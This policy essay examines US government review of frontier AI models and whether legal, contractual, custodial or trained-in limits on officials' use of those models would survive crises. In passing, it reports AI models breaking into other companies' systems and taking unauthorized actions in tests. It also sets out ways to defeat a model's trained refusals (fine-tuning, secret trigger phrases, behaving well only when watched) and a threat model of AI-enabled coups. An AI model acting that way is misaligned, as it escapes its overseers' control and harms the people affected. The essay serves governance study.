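The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August they showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies at the White House, and those present agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The administration declined to publish it, a decision Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The text was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out about it.

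Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and so leaves out many of the Chinese models that worry US officials, although a voluntary American review would have been unlikely to stop their developers from publishing them.

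A developer can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials asked for versions close to the finished product, presumably because testing an early version may miss abilities that later training adds. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and detailed logs record who accesses it. Several officials conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, who would then have less access to their unreleased model while the government examined it. Such a limit has a safety purpose. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in an episode that involved an unreleased model. Limiting employee access also gives spies fewer ways to steal the weights. But staff who cannot access the model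 may also be unable to see what officials are doing with it.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a letter in which senators asked which agencies would decide whether a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. The senators also warned that unpredictable restrictions might push customers toward Chinese models.

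### What officials may do during a review

No published rule limits officials to testing the models they can access. The June order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but it doesn't explain "use". The secret framework may define it, and a developer could write its own terms into a testing agreement. NIST's notice about the May agreements mentions evaluations, research and information sharing, but it doesn't mention a ban on anything else.

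Such a ban would be hard to write, because in cybersecurity a test can produce the same thing as an operation. Suppose evaluators test whether a model can break into a telephone network by giving it the software that runs many such networks, and it finds a previously unknown flaw. They have learned that the model is dangerous, and they also have a way into every network that uses the software. A rule that only allowed testing would not specify what evaluators may do with the flaw. It would also have to require them to report the flaw to the software's maker, or forbid them to pass it to colleagues who spy on foreign networks. The order's clearinghouse is supposed to get flaws repaired, but the order does not require evaluators to send it everything they find.

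The June order also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help agencies obtain frontier models for defending their networks. That is a sensible purpose, and a ban that cut agencies off from such tools could leave hospitals and power grids less safe. But with this separate lawful route to the models, officials can more easily obscure whether they are getting a model to review it or to use it, especially since the NSA has a leading part in the reviews and also wants the models for its own work.

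The access logs would help most if they recorded each request to the model as well as each person's name, and if someone outside the reviewing agencies read them. Neither Axios nor Nolan reports such an arrangement. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that discovered a misuse could not sue under it and would have to rely on a contract or another law.

### The proposals at the end of the year

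On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It will consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators, AI companies and others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The consultation could eventually produce limits on the government, but Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies that those limits would bind.

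In June Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute established a fair and transparent process. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That standard would have made the June ban much harder to impose, since the evidence Anthropic saw concerned a few minor flaws. Safety advocates thought the bill too weak. Proving that a catastrophe is imminent may be impossible until it is too late to prevent it, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from a high standard of proof.

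In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stricter legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would give officials more access to unreleased models, so the lack of a rule on what they may do with that access would matter more.

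| Measure | Limit on officials' use of models | Expiry date | Court check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, May | None in the public notice | None in the public notice | None in the public notice |
| Executive order, June | Left to the framework | None | No enforceable rights |
| Review framework, August | None reported | None reported, though each review lasts up to 30 days | None reported |
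| Super Intelligence Force, October | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | None reported | None reported | Yes, before the government blocks a model |
| Amodei's proposals, November | None among the main measures | None among the main measures | None among the main measures |

Other proposals address who should be in charge. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to run the reviews, "where it can be seen and questioned". The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. This comes closest to combining an expiry date with a court check. But these safeguards concern when the government may stop the public from using a model, and would do little to stop an agency from using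 it.

### A rapid expansion, with no retrenchment to judge

Before 2026, American developers decided when to release a model and to whom. That limit on the government has weakened. The June order still rules out mandatory licensing, but the government has blocked two models and delayed a third. There may also be a limit on how officials use the models they review, but nobody outside the process knows whether it exists, so it is untested at best.

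These events resemble the expansion stage of Higgs's model. The government went from rejecting oversight to exercising it in about two months. It used an export law written for other purposes, much as Franklin Roosevelt used the Trading with the Enemy Act on American banks. It also acted through requests and private meetings, which left Congress with little to vote on.

But part of the expansion might have happened without any alarm. Biden had required developers to report on their security as early as 2023, and the government had been testing models since 2024. The danger is also real and may be permanent. Besides the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, and Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions by two models during its tests in July. Posner and Vermeule would probably regard government review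 as a reasonable adjustment to a new technology, and on this evidence they would have a good case for some form of it.

Developers have not regained their earlier freedom to release new models without asking the government, despite a few steps since June that look like a retreat. The government lifted its export controls after eighteen days, which restored customers' access to existing models, and in September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone while keeping Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. Retrenchment in Higgs's sense comes after a crisis, and this one has no obvious end because every few months a stronger model gives officials a new reason to worry.

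Foreign competition could eventually weaken the government's control, as it helped to end the civilian nuclear monopoly in 1954. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in July that the United States could lose the AI race this way, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one test. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, instead expects any choke point to become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. Congress never granted this power by statute, so it has no expiry date that would force a vote. The next president will inherit it unless officials stop asking for delays, companies start refusing them, or Congress or a court steps in.

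## What the cases predict for a limit on government use of secured models

The table lists the limits from the earlier cases. The years run from when a limit gave way until it came back, so they include the crisis.

| Limit | Crisis | Outcome | Years until restoration | Cause of restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5(b) for wartime only | Bank panic of 1933 | Fell, then partly restored | 44 | Act of Congress |
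| No compulsory identity cards in Britain | Second World War | Fell, then restored | 12½ | Court case, new government |
| No general price controls | Second World War | Fell, then restored | 4½ | Expiring law, meat shortage, election |
| Privacy of international telegrams | Second World War, Cold War | Fell, then partly restored | 33 | Court rulings, Senate investigation |
| Civilian custody of atomic bombs | Korean War | Bent, then fell | Not in 75 years | — |
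| No seizure of steel mills without a statute | Korean War | Lasted | Eight weeks of breach | Supreme Court |
| Congress's veto over national emergencies | None (a 1983 court ruling) | Fell | Not in 41 years | — |
| Wall between intelligence and prosecutors | September 11 | Fell | Not in 25 years | — |
| No bulk collection of phone records | September 11 | Fell, then mostly restored | 14 | Leak, court ruling, expiry date |
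| Court order for each foreign target at an American company | September 11 | Fell | Not in practice, after 25 years | — |
| Limits on governors in Pennsylvania and Kentucky | Covid-19 | Bent, then restored | About 1 | New laws, a popular vote |
| No tariffs under emergency law | Emergencies declared in 2025 | Fell, then restored | About 1 | Supreme Court |
| Anthropic's two exceptions | None | Untested | — | — |
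| Developers' control over releases | Alarm about AI hacking, 2026 | Bent | Not in six months | — |

The table has only fourteen cases, and they are included because somebody wrote about them. It leaves out secret programs that nobody has exposed, and the steel case is its only example of a limit that survived a crisis. The cases also overlap, since one secret order in October 2001 broke two of the limits. Some labels are arguable too. For example, a strict reader might say that the limit on phone records never came back, because agencies can still buy records from data brokers. One or two new cases could change any pattern in the table.

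### What helped limits come back

The limits that returned soonest mostly applied to measures people could see. Shoppers noticed price controls, importers paid tariffs, and parents had children at home from closed schools. The limits on all three came back within five years. Hidden programs lasted longer. The government had collected phone records for twelve years by the time Congress restricted the practice, two years after a leak revealed it. Visibility did not guarantee a quick return, since everyone in Britain knew about identity cards for as long as they existed. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of personal burden, because the visible measures often took people's money or time.

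A forced vote helped limit government power when opponents were already waiting for one. Price controls and the bulk collection of phone records ended around their expiry dates, and Pennsylvania's legislature ended an emergency by declining to extend it. But Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act more than fifty times, and when the Patriot Act's weaker purpose rule was due to expire, Congress made it permanent.

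Powers lasted longer when the people who held them could decide when to give them up. British ministers alone could declare the wartime emergency over. Since 1985 a president with 34 loyal senators has been able to keep a national emergency going. In the steel and tariff cases, by contrast, a court could rule against the president without anyone's consent.

Limits were also weaker when the government already had what they covered. By the late 1960s the armed forces had the bombs, so the rule about civilian custody meant little. The NSA had copies of the telegrams, so it could search them for protesters' names without asking for new powers. After Congress left phone records with the companies in 2015, each search depended on someone outside the government. The railroads are an exception, because the government ran them for two years and then gave them back, but they had owners who wanted them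 returned.

Owners and other organized groups seem to have made a large difference. Steelmakers and importers stood to gain money from the limit and could hire lawyers, and ranchers could withhold their cattle. The people who sent telegrams had never met one another, and most never learned that the NSA had their messages.

A firewall around a secured model would do badly on visibility, because people wouldn't notice an agency running their messages through the model. It might do better on organized support, because AI developers are rich and a firewall protects their trade secrets and their customers' trust. But developers' interests differ from the public's. A developer might fight hard to stop an agency from copying its weights and care much less if the agency paid to use the model to read strangers' email. The other three features depend on how Congress or the company drafts the firewall.

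### A rough calculation

Some simple arithmetic shows how much these differences could matter. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Let *c* be the chance of a serious crisis in any year, *b* the chance that the limit falls in a crisis, and *r* the yearly chance that a fallen limit comes back. A limit in force then has a chance of *c* × *b* of falling each year. Over a long period, falls and restorations have to balance. If *S* is the share of years in which the limit is in force:

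*S* × *cb* = (1 − *S*) × *r*, so *S* = *r* / (*cb* + *r*)

A new limit starts in force, so its chance of being in force after *t* years is higher than *S* at first:

*S* + (1 − *S*) × (1 − *cb* − *r*)^*t*

A reasonable guess for *c* is 0.1. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) worried about what "only four or five attacks" like September 11 over half a century would do to civil liberties. That rate gives a yearly chance of 8 to 10 percent from terrorism alone. We can't estimate *b* from the table, because it omits most limits that survived a crisis, so the value of 0.5 below is a guess.

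The table gives a crude estimate of *r*. The limits that gave way were out of force for a total of about 275 years, and seven were restored at least in part, so the average rate was about 2.5 percent a year. Counting only the four nearly complete restorations lowers it to about 1.5 percent. Neither average describes a typical case, since three limits were restored within five years and two others have been out of force for more than forty.

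| *b* | *r* | Long-run share of years in force | Chance of being in force after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 67% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 44% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 29% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 44% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0 (strict ratchet) | 0% | 36% |

Under a strict ratchet, in which fallen limits are never restored, a limit has a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty years. If fallen limits are restored after ten years on average (*r* = 0.1), the limit is in force two-thirds of the time, but if restoration takes fifty years on average (*r* = 0.02), it is in force less than a third of the time. For people alive when the limit falls, slow restoration is not much better than none, so the dispute between the strong and weak versions of the ratchet thesis matters less than it might seem.

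Halving *b* and doubling *r* have the same long-run effect, because only the ratio of *cb* to *r* matters, but their effects differ over twenty years. Starting from *r* = 0.02, doubling *r* raises the chance that the limit is in force from 45 to 53 percent, while halving *b* raises it to 67 percent. Anyone drafting a firewall for the next two decades should therefore work first on keeping it in force during a crisis, unless it can be restored very quickly.

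The arithmetic assumes that a restored limit is as strong as the original, but Higgs would expect officials and the public to give it up more easily the next time. It also counts all years equally, but a ban on domestic surveillance matters most when officials badly want to break it. A limit that is in force 67 percent of the time may still be missing in the years Congress wrote it for.

### Statutes, contracts and custody

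The simplest firewall is a bare statute that forbids agencies from using a secured model for anything except protecting it. This would lower *b*, because officials would have to ask Congress for a change or break the law. It would do little for *r*, because once Congress had relaxed the ban, a president could veto any bill to restore it.

Government lawyers could also weaken a bare statute without changing its text by reinterpreting it in secret, as they did with the law on business records. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) considers what happens when a new executive inherits safeguards that others designed and tries to undermine them, openly or covertly. It argues that procedures meant to make officials easier to check can also make manipulation easier once power changes hands. Suppose a statute allows "security testing" and lists the records an agency must keep to prove that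 it was testing. A new administration could have its analysts read messages and use the list to produce records that make this look like testing.

Congress could add a sunset to the government's assistance. The ban on government use would be permanent, but the permission to work inside the data center would expire unless Congress renewed it, for example every two years. This would raise *r*, because if officials had broken the firewall, their opponents would only have to block a renewal to remove them from the data center.

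But Congress might renew the permission out of habit, or add a clause that lets existing work continue, as it did with Section 702. There is also a difficulty that the surveillance laws did not have, because the company needs the agency's help and would be an easier target for foreign intelligence services without it. Members of Congress would hesitate to let that help lapse even after a serious abuse, and the agency would know it. The threat of expiry would be more believable if only the access closest to the model expired, while guards and warnings about attacks could continue.

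A contract could lower *b* by letting the company refuse a new use during a crisis, and raise *r* by letting it withhold its next model until an abuse stops. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares rules by how hard they are to remove. It puts laws, which are hard to pass but also hard to repeal, at one end and a company's internal policies at the other. It describes contract terms as promising because a government cannot change them alone. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic only partly supports this view. Anthropic kept its two exceptions, but the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

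A contract limiting government use has another weakness when an agency also helps secure the model. A company that relies on the agency to keep foreign spies out would find it hard to threaten to end the relationship. It may also have no way of seeing what the agency does with an installed copy. A contract would work best if the company could replace the agency's help with private security for at least a few months during a dispute.

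Separate custody means that the people who guard the model cannot run it. An agency might control the gate and watch the network while only the company could send the model a request. Or each request might need approval from two bodies that do not answer to the same person. This lowers *b*, because an official who wanted to use the model in a crisis would first have to persuade or coerce someone outside the agency, which would take time and create witnesses.

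Separate custody fails if the custodian gives in. The telegraph companies held the telegrams in 1945 and gave the Army copies when it asked. The civilian commission held the bombs, and lawful exceptions emptied its stores over about fifteen years. Leaving the keys with the company is also risky. Davidson and colleagues list the leaders of AI companies, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to misuse advanced AI to take power. They want security strong enough to stop a company's senior executives.

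### A model that refuses unlawful orders

The limit could also be trained into the AI model. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) should refuse to break a core set of laws when they do the government's most important work. The core would include constitutional and criminal law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would obey their user even if that meant breaking the law.

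A soldier who receives an illegal order has a duty to refuse it and may go to prison for obeying. An AI system cannot be punished in any way that matters to it, so a government staffed by obedient systems would lose this check on illegal orders. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress should pay for the government's AI agents only if officials first show, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. They are most concerned with agents used in surveillance, investigations, prosecution, policing and prisons.

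The proposal needs some legal groundwork because the law now places duties on people and organizations. O'Keefe et al. (2025) would treat AI agents as "legal actors" that have duties but not necessarily rights. They answer the objection that an AI system is only a tool by comparing it to a knife. We blame a stabbing on the person who did it, but if the knife could perceive the coming murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They also think courts could handle laws that depend on intent or knowledge, for example by assuming that a system knows whatever a user has typed into it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a review of the proposal, notes that it borrows heavily from the ordinary law of agency, in which an employee must obey the law whatever the employer wants.

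This design would lower *b*. Unlike the others, it can stop a forbidden use inside a classified building without an outside witness or a brave official, because the model can refuse. It is unclear how far anyone could rely on that refusal.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on trained refusals. It tested 24 models from American and Chinese developers with requests in which a user asks for help taking power from someone else. The models refused 23.6 percent of these requests on average. They refused 13.8 percent when an individual would lose power and 41.3 percent when a whole society would. They also refused requests about power more often in government settings.

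These figures do not measure obedience to the law, because the requests named no illegal method, and a model that refused to help anyone compete for a rival's job would be useless. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have changed the answers. The differences between models are more worrying for a firewall. Averaged over every kind of request, refusal rates ran from 1.3 percent for one model to 35.2 percent for another, so an agency that disliked one developer's refusals could switch to a model that refused less often. The answers also varied slightly with the nationalities of the people involved, which should not happen in a legal safeguard.

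The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that safeguards are much easier to remove from models whose weights are public, because anyone can train the model further until it stops refusing. An agency that held the weights of a secured model could do the same, so this design depends on someone outside the agency holding them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that someone might build in a secret phrase that switches off the law-following, and that a model might behave lawfully only when it is being watched. A user could also lie to the model. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI systems usually know less than people do about their situation, which makes them easier to fool. A model in a sealed data center could hardly check a claim that Congress had declared war that morning.

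A model that is supposed to refuse unlawful orders will refuse very little if the president's lawyers can tell it that an order is lawful. One argument in LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* for using law instead of morality is that law has established ways to settle disagreements. Those ways can be slow when a program is secret. An ordinary appeals court ruled against the bulk collection of phone records nine years after a secret court had approved it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also acknowledge that it is an open question whether Congress can require such refusals without intruding on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

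The most important gap is that a harmful order may be legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate for acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a model trained only to follow the law would study purchased location records for the whole country. Training a model to obey the law could prevent this only if Congress banned it first.

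### Where the analogy with older powers is weak

A broken limit on government use of a capable AI model could be much harder to restore than one on telegrams. Davidson and colleagues observe that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that surpassed the best human experts could end that dependence. A leader could replace staff with systems loyal to one person. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that later spread through the government and the army. Or a few people could keep the best models for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

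Davidson and colleagues argue that a small group could then seize power even in an established democracy, and might hold it indefinitely by having AI systems pursue its goals. They expect less scrutiny in a crisis, when a head of state can deploy new systems quickly under emergency powers. In one of their scenarios, the head of state monitors the population with AI and prosecutes opponents selectively. The leader then attacks the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers.

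If that could happen, the rough calculation is too optimistic. It assumes that crises happen by chance, but officials who gained from them might cause them. It also assumes that a fallen limit always has some chance of returning. With *cb* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.1, a limit stands for twenty years on average and stays down for ten. If one fall in ten let officials entrench themselves for good, permanent loss would take about 290 years on average. If every second fall did, it would take about 50. Nobody knows what share of falls would lead to entrenchment, but that share matters more than the exact value of *r*.

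The paper acknowledges that its argument concerns AI far beyond what existed when it was written in April 2025, and that two of its three routes also require governments and armies to have handed much of their work to machines. Analysts who break a firewall to search domestic messages would still be many steps from a coup, and people could resist at each step.

But even a modest breach might last longer than the older ones did. The NSA had more telegrams than its analysts could read closely, whereas a model could read them all. Using a model would also mean that fewer people knew about the breach and could leak it. Secrets about both the telegrams and the phone records came out partly through people who had worked for intelligence agencies or their contractors.

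A model would also stay useful after the crisis. The British identity register was barely worth its cost, and the phone records produced almost no intelligence, so governments lost little by giving them up. An agency that used a model to look for saboteurs during a war could use it afterwards to look for tax evaders or illegal immigrants. With each new use, more officials would want to keep the model.

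AI models age quickly, which also favors restoration. The government's access to telegrams stayed valuable for decades, but an agency that wants the best model has to go back to a developer every few months, and the developer can object each time. The chance to object matters most for tasks that need the newest model, such as finding flaws in well-defended software, and less for surveillance, because an old model can still sort email.

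Companies can also resist. The telegraph companies asked for legal protection in 1945 but never sued the government. Anthropic sued within days of its designation in 2026, winning one case and losing the other. The larger developers have the money to keep fighting, but also a lot of government business to lose.

Finally, software can record every request to a model, though someone outside the agency has to read the logs. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register of every program that uses frontier systems, in which the government may classify the content of a record but not the fact that it exists. Under such a rule, the public would at least have known in 1950 that the Army had an arrangement with the telegraph companies. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to review logs for patterns and consider the user's role and duties, because a single request may look innocent. They note that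 reviewing logs afterwards helps mainly when misuse takes many requests. It therefore suits mass surveillance, which takes millions, but would be of little use against someone who needed only one plan for a cyberattack.

### Why an emergency exception may be safer than an absolute ban

The case for an absolute ban is that everyone can understand it and that exceptions tend to spread, as the exception for atomic bombs did. If a firewall allows no emergency use, any use is a violation, and nobody has to argue about whether the danger was serious enough.

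Ackerman respects this position but rejects it. He argues that no democratic government can keep public support after a devastating attack unless it acts to prevent another. If the law stops it from acting, politicians will override the law and the public will applaud them. He would rather allow strong measures for a short time and make them hard to extend. For the firewall, this means that a ban with no exceptions might have a higher *b* than one that allows controlled exceptions.

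In Ackerman's scheme, the executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was in session and for two if it was not. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60 percent of the votes, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. After six or seven months, 21 of the 100 senators could therefore end the emergency, whereas under the present law 34 senators can keep one going even if everyone else wants it to end.

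The rising threshold is also meant to change how politicians behave. A legislator who voted for the emergency twice can oppose it the third time without looking weak. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers carefully. South Africa has a simpler version that requires a bare majority at first and 60 percent for later extensions. Ackerman admires it but thinks one dominant party could keep winning such votes forever. Poland limits an emergency to 90 days, with one 60-day extension. Ackerman considers this limit a mistake because the danger may outlast the emergency powers, and he calls the resulting gap "an invitation to lawlessness".

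A government that needs the opposition's votes has a strong reason to hide its mistakes, so Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. The committees would report to the other legislators before each vote, in secret session if necessary, and an inquiry would follow the emergency. These safeguards would matter even more for secret use of an AI model than for mass arrests, which families would notice and complain about.

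He does not think courts alone can restrain emergency powers. The Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1944. President Ford formally rescinded the order behind it in 1976, and Congress voted to compensate the victims in 1988. Correction this slow may be tolerable if emergencies come once in a lifetime, but not if they come every ten years.

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object that Ackerman's scheme is "broad where it needs to be narrow". They doubt that the most useful measures against terrorism are dramatic and brief, because agencies more often need modest powers all the time, such as better ways to translate and compare information. They also expect politicians to overuse the scheme, since a politician would find it hard to tell the families of a dozen people killed by terrorists in a shopping mall that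 the attack was not an emergency. If attacks came every five years and each emergency lasted six months, the emergency powers would apply a tenth of the time.

Ackerman replied in *This Is Not a War* (2004) that presidents without an emergency law will speak of war instead, and that a war on terrorism has no end. He concedes that no design can guarantee protection against the worst cases. His reply describes American politics after 2001 well, but it does less to answer the complaint that the powers are too broad.

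A firewall can meet that complaint more easily than a whole constitution can. Protecting a laboratory from spies is the kind of constant, narrow work that Tribe and Gudridge have in mind, and ordinary law could govern it. Only the exception to the ban on use would require an emergency. That exception could specify the kind of data, the office responsible and the purpose, such as searching the control systems of power stations for a particular piece of malware.

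With one crisis every ten years and a six-month exception each time, the ban would be suspended about 5 percent of the time. In the rough calculation, it is out of force 71 percent of the time if *r* is 0.02 and 33 percent if *r* is 0.1. This comparison favors the exception because it assumes that officials stay within its terms and stop when a vote fails. But if the exception only reduced the ban's failures from one crisis in two to one in four, that would still be a considerable gain.

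A lawful exception is more necessary when a model will refuse any banned request. Ackerman discusses a suggestion by Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet that officials in an extreme emergency should openly break the law and let the public judge them afterwards, but he fears that such lawlessness would escalate. A human officer could choose to break the law, but a model trained to obey an absolute ban would refuse even when nearly everyone would have wanted it to help. Officials who foresaw this would have a good argument for never installing such a model.

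Congress would have trouble binding itself to the rising majorities. Ackerman admits that a constitutional amendment has no chance and proposes an ordinary statute, but Tribe and Gudridge think a statute that sets voting thresholds for Congress raises constitutional questions too. A later Congress could also repeal it by a simple majority. If the company kept custody of the model, it could partly make up for this weakness by giving the agency credentials that stop working on the expiry date. Access would then end unless someone acted to renew it.

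Some uses should stay forbidden even in an emergency. Ackerman would keep many extreme measures off limits throughout, including torture. Davidson and colleagues propose that government AI should never serve partisan interests. A firewall could apply the same rule by allowing no exception for searches aimed at opposition politicians, journalists or election officials. It is hard to think of a foreign attack that would make those searches necessary, and they are the ones most likely to prevent the limit from being restored.
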